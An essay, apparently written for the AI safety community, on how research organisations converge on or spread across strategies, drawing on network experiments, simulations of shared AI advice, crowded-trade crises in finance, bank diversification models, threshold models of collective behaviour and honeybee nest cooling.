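Many other things can keep rival approaches in use for longer. In later models, these include mild confirmation bias, moderate distrust between two groups of researchers, and one group's refusal to share its results. In the last case, only the group that withholds its results benefits, since it sees everyone else's data as well as its own. An AI company that reads all the public safety research but publishes little of its own would be in this position.

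A field should not deliberately encourage most of these. Bias and distrust can lead to lasting polarisation, and secrecy deprives other people of evidence they need. It is more practical for funders to coordinate who works on what, for regulators to make companies share results, and for the field to give more attention to competent researchers it tends to overlook. These measures add variety without requiring anyone to ignore good data.

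### Experiments with people

Experiments on groups of people have given conflicting results. In Mason, Jones and Goldstone's *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), participants guessed numbers, received a score for each guess and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Groups tended to converge on similar answers even when a different answer was just as good. Less connected groups seemed to do better when good answers were harder to find.

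*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better than groups with slower networks, even though the problem had features that should have favoured the slower networks.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the reverse in competitions between data scientists. In each trial they randomly assigned people to two teams, one with an efficient network and one with an inefficient one, and gave both the same problem. The teams with inefficient networks found better solutions. Derex and Boyd (2016) also found an advantage for partly connected groups, which kept a wider range of solutions and arrived at complex ones that fully connected groups never produced.

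Part of the explanation may be how people use the solutions they see. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members adopt the solution that most of their contacts propose, and less connected groups do better when members copy whoever is doing best. Solutions spread more slowly when people follow the majority, because a new one needs several supporters first, and this leaves more time to explore. Brackbill and Centola's participants took up only solutions that improved their score, which is closer to copying the best.

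The benefit of contact also depends on whether people do more than copy each other. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) describes a model in which people can work together to find solutions they would not have found alone. Sparse networks did better when people mostly copied, and dense networks did better when people mostly collaborated. Groups that only copied often did worse than people who worked independently. This suggests that two safety organisations may gain from close contact if they combine a method for inspecting models with knowledge of how regulators work, but may not if they adopt each other's strategic plans.

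Participants in all these experiments received a score within minutes or days, and none had a career or an organisation at stake. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how a group searches for an answer than about whether a director will keep an unpopular programme open for five years.

A model without networks also gives some support for diversity. Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, simulated scientists who influence each other only through the current consensus. Some make small changes to it, some test its limits, some ignore it and try new ideas, and some repeat the previous experiment. Those who tried new ideas found the truth faster, but an even mix of all four types gave the best balance between finding the truth early, keeping it, and producing results that others could repeat.

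### When everyone asks the same AI

AI systems could become a new source of uniformity if many researchers take advice from the same ones. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated communities of 100 researchers to find out when this would matter. In their model, a research strategy is a set of 20 yes-or-no decisions, which gives about a million possible strategies. The value of each decision depends on nine others, and a change that helps one researcher may harm another. A community can therefore get stuck on a strategy that no single change would improve, even though a very different strategy would be better.

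In each round, a researcher has a 10% chance of copying their most successful neighbour. Otherwise they either try changing one decision within their own expertise or ask an AI system for advice. They accept a change only if it improves their results. The AI can advise on 10 of the 20 decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other 10, such as how to involve patients in a trial.

Fazelpour and colleagues compared three kinds of advice with having no AI at all.

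| Advice | What the AI recommends | Effect on final results |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The most successful researcher's choices on the ten decisions | Helps if the two halves of the problem are largely separate and researchers ask only moderately often |
| Randomised | The same ten choices from a random researcher in the top tenth | Helps only where the halves are largely separate, but holds up better under heavy use |
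| Personalised | The one change that would most improve this researcher's own strategy | Helps under a much wider range of conditions |

Uniform advice helped when at least 80% of the links between decisions fell within the same half of the problem. At 70% or less, it made little difference at best and did harm when researchers relied on it heavily. The most successful researcher's choices had worked in combination with that person's other ten decisions and often did not suit another researcher's. Researchers who rejected the advice also lost a round in which they could have explored for themselves.

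Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average, measured by how many decisions researchers differed on over the whole run. This did no harm where the advice led everyone to a better strategy. It harmed capable communities most. When each researcher had expertise in only five of the 20 decisions, uniform advice still gave a small benefit at the end of the run. When each had expertise in 15, early gains often turned into losses, because the researchers would have found a better strategy if they had not converged so soon.

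To check why personalised advice worked, Fazelpour and colleagues also tested an AI that recommended all ten choices of another researcher, picking the one whose choices would best suit the person asking. This did much better than uniform advice, so personalised advice helped because it fit the researcher's situation, and not only because it suggested smaller changes.

Strategies in AI safety are probably hard to separate in this way. The value of a technique for monitoring models depends on whether companies will pay to use it, and the value of a law requiring monitoring depends on whether the technique works. If 50 organisations asked the same AI system for a strategy but described their circumstances only vaguely, they could all receive advice suited to the most successful one. But the simulation probably overstates the benefit of personalised advice, because its AI has information about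 each researcher's circumstances and the exact result of every change it suggests. The researchers can also tell immediately whether a suggestion has helped.

### Deadlines and weak feedback

The researchers in Zollman's model have 10,000 rounds and see whether each attempt works or fails. A safety organisation may have only a few years, and may never find out whether its strategy would have prevented a catastrophe, so it has to rely on indirect signs. An interpretability team can test whether its method explains a present-day model, but that doesn't show whether the method would expose a much more capable model that was hiding something. A policy group may get its bill passed and still not know whether the law would hold in a crisis.

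A short calculation with invented numbers shows how these two problems interact. Suppose one of two strategies is right, and the field thinks there is a 60% chance that it is strategy A. Each year that the whole field spends on the right strategy is worth 1 unit. Returns are linear, so that any benefit from trying both comes only from learning. The field can commit to A now, or divide itself evenly for two years and then put everyone on whichever strategy looks better. If it has *T* years and picks the right strategy after the trial with probability *r*, committing now is worth 0.6*T* and testing first is worth

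1 + *r*(*T* − 2).

| Years left | Commit now | Test first, strong feedback (*r* = 90%) | Test first, weak feedback (*r* = 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

Testing is worthwhile if more than about 2.7 years are left when feedback is strong, or more than six when it is weak. If the trial taught the field nothing, *r* would stay at 60% and testing would always leave the field worse off. Learning would then be no reason to divide the field's effort, though there could still be other good reasons, such as diminishing returns.

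A deadline also changes how much early convergence matters. In the simulation of AI advice, communities that used uniform advice were ahead in the first tenth of the run even where they later fell behind. A field confident that it had very little time might reasonably accept falling behind later in return for an early lead, but if it turned out to have longer, it would have given up the better strategy.

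The field gives up much less by testing if a small team can produce the evidence. Suppose only a tenth of the field works on the less likely strategy during the two-year trial, and the field learns just as much as it would from an even split. The trial years are worth 1.16 units instead of 1, and even with weak feedback, testing is worthwhile when more than 2.8 years are left, down from six. This depends on the team being large enough to give its approach a fair trial. If a team of two fails, it may be only because two people were too few, and the rest of the field could easily mistake the failure for evidence against the approach.

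## Crowded trades in finance and what carries over to research

Investors also change strategy together, and economists can follow the damage day by day because markets record prices continuously. Crises in 1998 and 2007 show that investors can cause a collapse none of them wanted, even when each acts prudently. The part of this process that depends on borrowed money and market prices has no close equivalent in research.

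### How a crowded trade collapses

A *crowded trade* is a position held by so many similar investors that they move the price against themselves when they exit together. It often begins when investors study the same data with similar models and so buy the same assets. As more money arrives, the profit on each dollar shrinks, and they borrow more to keep up their returns. Then one of them has to sell quickly, perhaps because of losses elsewhere. The sale lowers prices, so the other holders lose money. Some reach their own loss limits, and others receive a margin call, which is a lender's demand for more collateral. They sell too, and prices fall further.

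Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own and borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of shares. Its lender lets it hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If the price falls by 5%, the shares are worth $95 million and the fund has only $15 million of its own left. It may now hold only $75 million of shares, so it must sell $20 million, about a fifth of its holdings.

The price falls further when more funds are in the same position. In the table, every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, and nobody outside the group buys.

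| Identical funds | Total fall in price | Own money left in each fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | $14.8 million |
| 10 | 7.7% | $13.0 million |
| 25 | 16.3% | $7.5 million |
| 40 | 28.9% | $2.6 million |

A fund that checked only its own accounts would see the same risk in every row. But the same shock would make it lose about a quarter of its money if it were alone, and 87% if it were one of 40 funds.

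### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, an investment fund that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. It specialised in fixed-income arbitrage, trying to profit from small price differences between related bonds. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes its collapse as a spiral of margin calls and forced sales.

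On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its government bonds. Investors around the world moved into safer assets, and the difference in yield between risky and safe bonds widened. LTCM and other funds with similar positions had extreme losses over the next few days. Their lenders demanded more collateral, so the funds sold bonds that were hard to sell quickly, which caused more losses and more demands for collateral.

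The damage did not spread to every kind of hedge fund. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy for trading US shares and found no sign of stress in it that August. Nine years later, trouble that again began in the bond and credit markets hit the same strategy hard.

### Quantitative equity funds, August 2007

The funds that suffered in 2007 used computer models to trade shares. Many were "market-neutral", meaning that they bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so that a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' own trades, so they used their simulated strategy as a stand-in. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The weight on each share is

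−(*R* − *R*ₘ)/*N*,

where *R* is the share's return on the previous day, *R*ₘ is the average return and *N* is the number of shares.

Before trading costs, this strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to growing competition, better trading technology and calmer markets, among other causes. A fund with positions worth twice its own money in 1998 would have needed positions worth almost nine times its own money to earn the same return in 2007. By the start of 2007, funds in the two relevant categories of one hedge-fund database managed more than $160 billion.

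The table shows the strategy's daily returns in the second week of August, alongside those of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The last column assumes the fund holds positions worth eight times its own money.

| Date | S&P 500 | Strategy without borrowing | Strategy with borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| 7 August | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
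| 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund that borrowed this much and kept its positions all week would have lost 5.5%. It would have lost 14.6% if it had halved them before trading began on Friday 10 August, and 23.6% if it had sold them all. Many managers did cut their positions during the week, so they missed part of the recovery. The press reported that well-known funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

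Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had sold its share portfolio in a hurry, possibly to cover losses on mortgage investments. On 7 and 8 August the wider market rose, so general bad news cannot explain the strategy's losses. The rebound also suggests that the shares had not become less valuable. If the strategy had stopped working for some lasting reason, prices would probably not have recovered so much in one day.

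They called these conclusions tentative and later revised the timing. In records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs of a brief sell-off on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, the day before the strategy's large losses began. From 8 August, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell also withdrew some of their money. Khandani and Lo also found that funds had begun to unwind their positions in July and continued until the end of the year, so the sudden losses were part of a much slower withdrawal.

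The funds had similar positions partly because they had studied the same price histories and found the same profitable patterns. Many also managed their risks with commercial software from a few suppliers. A fund could choose its shares independently and still have much the same exposures as its competitors.

### Why investors cannot see the crowd

Before August 2007, few people in the industry knew how crowded these strategies had become. Stein (2009) gives a general reason in *Presidential Address*: for many strategies, which he calls "unanchored", an investor cannot know how many others are entering the same trade at the same time.

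An anchored strategy starts from an estimate of what an asset is worth. If an investor thinks a share is worth $100 and it trades at $95, other buyers will push the price towards $100, and the investor can see the opportunity shrinking. An investor using an unanchored strategy, such as buying whatever rose last month, gets no such warning. When other people follow the same strategy, prices rise, and the rise looks like a reason to buy more.

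Borrowing makes hidden crowds more dangerous. In Stein's account, an investor may borrow the amount that is best for itself without allowing for the harm its forced sales would do to others. He concludes that rules on how much of their own money investors must use could help in some cases. If each of the 40 funds in the earlier example had to put up $40 million of its own money to hold its $100 million of shares, the 5% shock would lead to a total fall of 10.6% instead of 28.9%.

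VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* argues that an institution that becomes more like its competitors makes joint failures more likely, without taking into account the extra risk to them. Managers can add to this similarity by copying one another to protect their reputations.

### Safer banks and a more fragile system

Each fund in 2007 looked well diversified, with several hundred positions on a typical day, but the funds' portfolios overlapped. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that diversification can lower every institution's risk of failure while making it more likely that they all fail together.

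His model has two banks and two assets. *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) restates it with explicit formulas. Suppose the final values of the two assets are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A bank fails if its portfolio is worth less than 10. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail.

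Now suppose each bank swaps half its asset for half of the other's. Both then hold the same mixture, and both fail if the two assets' values add up to less than 20. If the two values are plotted on a 100 by 100 square, the outcomes where this happens form a triangle with an area of 20 × 20 / 2 = 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Each bank's chance of failing drops from 10% to 2%, but the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2%.

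The mixture usually helps. If the assets turn out to be worth 1 and 60, the swap prevents the one bank failure that would have happened without it. But if they are worth 1 and 15, the average is 8, so both banks fail instead of one.

Partial swaps fall in between. If each bank puts a share *r* of its money, between 10% and 50%, into the other asset, each fails with probability 0.005/(*r*(1 − *r*)) and both fail with probability 0.01/(1 − *r*). The last column of the table assumes that one failure costs 1 unit and a joint failure costs 10, because two failed banks are harder to replace than one.

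| Share in the other asset | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0.28 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 0.20 |

With these costs, swapping a quarter is best. Swapping half is still better than swapping nothing unless a joint failure costs more than 18 times as much as a single one. Wagner concludes more generally that full diversification is no longer desirable once joint failures carry an additional cost, and that the best amount of diversification may be arbitrarily low.

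Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's mathematics but dispute his case for discouraging diversification. Banks and their regulators commonly use value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a bank has only a small, stated probability of exceeding. Under a wide range of conditions, diversification lowers this figure, both for each bank and for the two banks combined. Swapping assets also changes only who bears the loss, so the combined value of the banks' assets falls below 20 in 2% of cases whether they swap or not.

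Who is right depends on what causes the harm. If the harm depends only on the banks' total losses, the swap does not change it. If people suffer more when no working bank is left, the chance of a joint failure matters, and value at risk does not measure that chance.

Beale and colleagues (2011) used a model of many banks to show that variety between banks can reduce systemic risk. Kobayashi (2012), in *Diversity among banks may increase systemic risk*, replied that variety can also increase it, for example when there are two banks and the failure of either would bring down the other. Both banks would then be lost 19% of the time if they held separate assets, because that is how often at least one would fail, but only 2% of the time if they held identical mixtures of assets.

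Having more assets to choose from makes it easier to protect each bank without giving the banks identical portfolios. With four independent assets, one bank could split its money between two and the other bank between the remaining two. Each would fail 2% of the time, and both would fail together only 0.04% of the time. Each bank could cut its own risk to about 0.1% by holding all four assets, but if both did so, they would always fail together, and the chance of losing both would rise from 0.04% to about 0.1%.

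### Shared forecasts and hedged organisations

Wagner's argument applies to research better than the spiral of forced sales does, because the spiral depends on market prices and borrowed money. Wagner's argument requires only that institutions protect themselves in similar ways and that a joint failure does disproportionate harm.

For AI safety organisations, adopting the best available forecast could have the same effect as swapping assets. Suppose ten organisations each rely on their own forecast, and each forecast independently leads to the wrong strategy 30% of the time. The chance that six or more choose the wrong strategy is 4.7%. If all ten then adopt a specialist's forecast that is wrong only 20% of the time, each is less likely to choose the wrong strategy, and the expected number that do so falls from three to two. But they would now all be wrong at the same time, so the chance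 that most of them are wrong rises from 4.7% to 20%.

METR's time horizons somewhat resemble the commercial risk software of 2007, in that both give many organisations a common picture of the world. But the funds used the software to manage their holdings, so it could lead them directly into similar positions. A time horizon gives no guidance on whether to hire engineers or lawyers, and MIRI and ARIA drew different conclusions from similar progress in AI.

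An organisation can also hedge by dividing its staff between strategies, which may protect it but does not necessarily add variety to the field. If ten organisations each put half their staff on interpretability and half on safety tests, the field has the same division of effort as if five specialised in each. A funder would therefore be wrong to count the ten hedged organisations as ten independent bets.

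Whether such hedging makes joint failure more likely depends on how many of its strategies an organisation needs to succeed. Suppose two strategies each fail 40% of the time, independently. If two organisations each specialise in a different strategy and close if it fails, both close 16% of the time. If both organisations pursue both strategies and can survive on one success, both still close 16% of the time, but each organisation's own risk of closing falls from 40% to 16%. If they need both strategies to succeed, perhaps because half a team is too small to continue, both close 64% of the time. Wagner's trade-off therefore matters most for organisations that could not survive the failure of one strategy.

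### Crowding without a price

Hidden crowding is probably at least as common in research as in finance, because research has no price that rises as more teams enter a topic. Suppose a new problem has room for three useful teams. Twelve organisations learn of it, and each starts a team with probability 25%, without knowing what the others will do. On average three teams start, but there is a 5% chance that six or more do and a 3% chance that none does. If all twelve react the same way to the same news, either twelve teams start or none.

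AI safety is a small enough field for people to reduce this problem by talking to each other, and some organisations publish their plans. An investor would often lose money by revealing a trade before completing it, but a nonprofit that wants to avoid duplication has good reason to announce a project early. Some organisations may still keep projects private because they are concerned about funding and credit. Outsiders can learn about those projects from staff pages and job advertisements, but only months after the organisation has made its decision.

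Organisations that crowd into a topic also compete for the same people, as MATS found when it looked for governance mentors. Policymakers' attention may be even more limited. If a legislator's adviser has time for only four meetings a month on AI, forty groups taking turns would each get one meeting every ten months, and the adviser may hear much the same briefing each time.

However, researchers can benefit from a crowd in ways that investors usually do not. Suppose each team publishes one tool a year, which saves every other team on the same topic two weeks of work. Ten teams on one topic save each other 180 weeks a year, while two groups of five on separate topics save 80 in total. A popular research topic may therefore be productive because it is popular. This does not overturn the case for spreading effort, because the gains eventually shrink as teams produce tools that others already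 have.

Policy groups can also share drafts and legal analysis, but sharing doesn't increase the number of meetings legislators have time for. The warning about crowded trades may therefore apply more strongly to competition for policymakers' time than to technical work whose results anyone can use.

### When others leave

The spiral of forced sales carries over poorly to research. When one fund sells, the others' holdings lose value within minutes, and their lenders can require them to sell as well. When a laboratory drops a line of research, no lender demands anything from the laboratories that continue, and they may gain by hiring some of the people who left.

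But departures can also hurt those who stay. A research group needs colleagues who can check its work, recruits who have heard of its subject and funders who still believe in it. After MIRI closed its technical programme, few people were left in agent foundations. Researchers in such a small group may lose more from having fewer colleagues than they gain from less competition. If their funder treats MIRI's departure as evidence against the subject, one exit can lead to another, though over years instead of days.

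The collapse of FTX, which hit organisations with unrelated research at the same time, is the closest AI safety has come to a forced sale. Khandani and Lo's comparison of 1998 and 2007 suggests why one shock can harm unrelated work. By 2007 more firms traded both credit and shares, so losses in one market could force sales in the other. They suspect that larger sums and heavier borrowing in share trading also contributed. A funder that supports many kinds of work connects them in a similar way, since a loss anywhere in its finances can affect all its grantees.

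Research organisations usually have more time to reconsider than a fund facing a margin call, but they get much less help recognising a mistake. On 10 August 2007, three days after the strategy's large losses began, the rebound gave investors strong evidence that the shares had been too cheap, and anyone with spare money had a reason to buy them. People have no similar financial incentive to take up a neglected research topic, and credit for a discovery may come decades later or never. The bacterial theory of ulcers, for example, stayed neglected for far longer than any of these share prices stayed low.

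Reversing a mistake also takes longer in research. A fund that sold on Thursday could buy the same shares back on Friday at a worse price. A laboratory that dismissed a specialised team might need years to rebuild it, and some members would never return. Research is therefore less prone than finance to sudden collapses but probably more prone to lasting losses.

### Reserves

Funds that could keep their positions through 9 August recovered most of their losses the next day. Khandani and Lo note that this took "fortitude" and lenders who did not withdraw credit. For a research organisation, the equivalent of a patient lender is a long grant or money in the bank.

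The swings in AGI timelines in 2025 and 2026 show how much a few extra months of reserves could matter. Suppose an organisation's work was most useful if AGI was near, and its funder withdrew in October 2025, when slower progress looked likely. With three months of reserves it would have closed in January 2026, but with six it would still have been open in February, when opinion had swung back towards short timelines, and it could have approached the same funder again.

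Reserves of this kind are expensive because the money set aside can't be spent on research in the meantime, and if the funder was right to withdraw, six more months of work may add little. Reserves also help only if opinion reverses before they run out, which nobody can know in advance.

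## Identical or spread switching thresholds

In a crowded trade, funds with similar loss limits all sell after the same fall in prices. Similarly, organisations with the same switching threshold would all change strategy on the same evidence. *Threshold spread* is how far switching thresholds differ across a field's organisations. If some organisations switch early and others late, a small change in the evidence leads only a few of them to switch.

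### One threshold or ten

Suppose ten organisations of equal size all rely on one forecast, and each leaves technical research for policy once the forecast gives policy a 50% chance of being the right strategy. All ten switch when the forecast rises from 49% to 51%. Kitcher's imagined chemists all gave up phlogiston in this way.

If the ten organisations instead have thresholds of 19, 30, 37, 42, 47, 53, 58, 63, 70 and 81%, five have switched when the forecast is 49%. The same five have switched at 51%, and seven have switched at 60%.

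These thresholds come from the earlier square-root example, in which the best share of the field to move was *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). If the share of organisations with thresholds at or below *p* equals the same expression, the share that has switched is the best share at every value of *p*. Each organisation can then switch completely, without splitting its staff between two strategies. Ten organisations can only approximate this. When *p* is 60%, for example, the best share is 69%, and the closest they can get is seven out of ten, or 70%.

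The table compares a field in which everyone has a threshold of 50% with a large field whose thresholds follow the formula.

| Probability that the new strategy is right | Share switched, one threshold | Share switched, spread thresholds | Expected value, one threshold | Expected value, spread thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 16% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0% | 31% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 49% | 0% | 48% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
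| 51% | 100% | 52% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 100% | 69% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 100% | 84% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Spreading thresholds is different from being cautious. If all ten organisations raised their shared threshold from 50% to 80%, none would switch when the forecast gave the new strategy a 70% chance of being right. The whole field would stay on a strategy with a 30% chance of being right, which is worse than if everyone had switched.

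Spread thresholds also reduce the number of people who switch strategy and then switch back when a forecast reverses. If all 1,100 people in the field share a threshold of 50%, they all switch twice when the forecast rises from 45% to 55% and falls back, as opinion about timelines did in 2025 and 2026. With spread thresholds, about 220 people do.

The ideal spread of thresholds depends on how quickly returns diminish. Under the square-root assumption, the middle 80% of organisations should have thresholds between 25% and 75%. If returns diminish more slowly, so that value is the share raised to the power 0.8, that range should narrow to between 39% and 61%. With linear returns, every organisation should have the same threshold, 50%. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closest for AI safety.

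Organisations with the same threshold can still switch about as gradually if they disagree about the evidence. Suppose every organisation has a threshold of 50%, but their estimates are spread evenly over the ten points on either side of a central figure. When that figure moves from 49% to 51%, the share that has switched rises only from 45% to 55%. Switching becomes more abrupt as organisations come to rely on the same few measurements and their estimates move closer together. Varied thresholds would keep it gradual even if every organisation had the same estimate.

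### When everyone misreads the evidence

So far the shared forecast has been correct. Suppose instead that the evidence, properly understood, gives the new strategy a 50% chance of being right, but a flaw in a popular measurement makes every organisation read it as 70%. If everyone moves, the expected value is 0.50. With spread thresholds 84% move, and the expected value is

0.5 × √0.84 + 0.5 × √0.16 = 0.66.

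An even split gives the best possible result, 0.71, so spreading the thresholds avoids about three quarters of the loss the mistake would have caused.

If the flaw is larger and everyone reads 90%, spread thresholds help much less. Almost 99% of the field switches, and the expected value is only 0.55, which recovers about a quarter of the loss. Too few organisations have thresholds above 90% to make up for the rest.

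In general, if the true probability is *q* and everyone reads *p*, spread thresholds give an expected value of

(*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)) / √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

| True probability | What everyone reads | All move | Spread thresholds | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
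| 30% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The last row shows the opposite mistake, where the new strategy is very likely to be right but the field is only mildly persuaded. If every organisation has a threshold of 50%, they all switch and the field gets nearly the best result by luck, whereas a field with spread thresholds does worse because the organisations with higher thresholds have not yet switched. Spread thresholds therefore help most when the field is overconfident.

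The weakness of spread thresholds is that every organisation still takes the shared reading at face value. If organisations have reason to doubt the reading, they should adjust it before applying their thresholds. Suppose the reading is 90%, but the field thinks there is an even chance that the measurement is worthless, in which case the true figure would be 50%. The field should act on the average, 70%, and keep 16% of its people on the old strategy instead of 1%.

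A field cannot correct in this way for a flaw that nobody suspects, so it needs some organisations with different evidence. If a fifth of the organisations used another source and correctly read 50% while the rest read 90%, the expected value with spread thresholds would rise from 0.55 to 0.64. If half used the other source, the expected value would be 0.68. Spread thresholds can protect a field against modest shared errors, but for large ones it needs people who use other data or reason from other models.

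### Thresholds that depend on other people

A switching threshold is a level of evidence. The best-known work on thresholds, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), instead defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of other people who must act before that person will. *The Spread of Innovations through Social Learning* (Young, 2005) uses a threshold closer to a switching threshold, in which people adopt an innovation once its apparent advantage is large enough to overcome their prior beliefs. But in Young's model the evidence comes from earlier adopters' experience, so the two kinds of threshold can overlap.

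Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 will riot alone and breaks a window. This brings in the person with a threshold of 1, those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting. The two crowds have 99 people in common, yet a newspaper would probably describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

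The general rule is short. If *F*(*r*) is the share of people with thresholds at or below *r*, and *r*(*t*) is the share rioting at time *t*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Spreading thresholds makes a field move gradually when organisations respond to evidence, but it can set off a chain reaction when they respond to each other. If all 100 people in the crowd had a threshold of 25, nobody would start a riot. Granovetter kept the average at 25 but varied the thresholds along a normal distribution. As he widened the distribution, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, because there were now enough people at every step to bring in the next.

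Organisations probably respond to both evidence and each other. Suppose that each switch among the ten organisations from the start adds five percentage points to the probability that the others assign to the new strategy. If the evidence alone supports 26%, the organisation with a threshold of 19% switches. This raises the others' probability to 31%, so the organisation with a threshold of 30% also switches, and no others do. If the evidence supports 29%, eight switch in the same way. On the evidence alone, only one would have switched in either case. Organisations with different thresholds may therefore lose most of the protection against switching together if they keep treating each switch as fresh evidence.

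Macy and Evtushenko questioned how fragile such chains are in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020). In Granovetter's model, people always act exactly when the number of others acting reaches their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko let them occasionally act too early, fail to act, or drop out again, with an average error rate of 3%. They drew crowds of 100 at random from a population near Granovetter's critical point. Without errors, about a quarter of the crowds rioted almost completely and the others hardly at all. All the crowds eventually rioted when errors were allowed, because sooner or later somebody acted too early and filled the gap in the chain of thresholds.

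Groups of ten, however, remained nearly as unpredictable with errors as without them, since each had fewer members who might bridge a gap. Some AI safety research areas have ten organisations or fewer, so whether a shift spreads through one of them may depend on whether a particular director happens to be easy to persuade.

*Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) offers a possible way to tell identical thresholds from spread ones in data. Contagion, social influence and learning from others' results each leave a characteristic "footprint" on the curve of how many people have adopted something over time. Drawing such a curve for AI safety would require many dated switches, and the 11 recorded changes of direction since 2005 are too few.

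### How honeybees avoid overreacting

Honeybees respond to temperature at different thresholds. Workers keep the brood nest, where the young develop, at about 35 °C. They fan their wings and evaporate water when it is too warm, and huddle and shiver when it is too cold. Each worker starts to fan without orders, when the temperature passes her own threshold. That threshold depends partly on her genes, and workers in a colony usually have different fathers because the queen mates with many males.

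*Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (Jones et al., 2004) found that colonies with several fathers tended to keep steadier temperatures than colonies with one. *Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest* (Jones and Vennaas, 2005), a Dutch adaptation of the study, describes three experiments. The first compared four colonies whose queens had received sperm from a single male with four whose queens had mated naturally. The researchers gave all the colonies similar numbers of workers and amounts of brood, and measured nest temperatures for four weeks.

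| | One father | Many fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 35 °C | 35 °C |
| Range | 33.8–36.2 °C | 34.6–35.4 °C |

The average temperatures were equal, but temperatures in the one-father colonies varied three times as much. In the second experiment, the researchers heated the air around the hives to 40 °C for an hour, and temperatures in the one-father colonies varied almost four times as much. Their explanation is that workers with the same father have similar thresholds, so they start cooling or heating at nearly the same moment and overshoot.

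The third experiment tested whether a bee's father affects her fanning. In two colonies with five fathers each, the researchers raised the outside temperature from 25 to 40 °C in steps, collected bees fanning at the entrance and identified their fathers from DNA. In one colony, the daughters of two fathers did hardly any of the fanning, while the daughters of two others were very active. In the other colony, the fanning was shared more evenly. Graham, Myerscough and Jones later reproduced the general pattern in simulations with varied thresholds (*Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature*).

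The first experiment used only eight colonies, and the two groups also differed in how their queens had mated, which might have had effects of its own. The temperature records are still good evidence that varied thresholds can stabilise a group without changing its average behaviour.

The bee results are weaker evidence about research organisations. Every bee can feel the nest cool when enough bees fan, but METR's time horizons do not fall when enough organisations move into policy. The nearest equivalent to this cooling is that an extra person adds less as policy work becomes crowded, which directors may not notice for years. A laboratory also cannot reverse a change of strategy as quickly as a bee can stop fanning. The experiment did not test shared error either, since a bee that feels heat is normally right that the nest is warm.

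Bees respond to other bees as well as to temperature. Scientific American's *Cooling down in honeybees is affected by what others are doing* reports that Chelsea Cook and Michael Breed heated bees alone, in threes and in tens, and saw fanning in 19% of single bees, 33% of bees in threes and 48% of bees in tens. The larger groups also started fanning at lower temperatures. A bee's threshold is therefore partly like the thresholds in Granovetter's model, although foragers, the bees that collect food, fanned less overall and did not respond to group size.

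The first bees to respond may not be the best judges of temperature, either. In a test on two Canadian colonies, *The Weak Worker Hypothesis* found that the bees that began fanning first had the lowest heat tolerance. An organisation may likewise switch early because its old strategy was already failing, as MIRI's research programme had been, rather than because it understood the new evidence sooner. Its early move is then weaker evidence about whether others should follow.

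### When the lowest threshold decides

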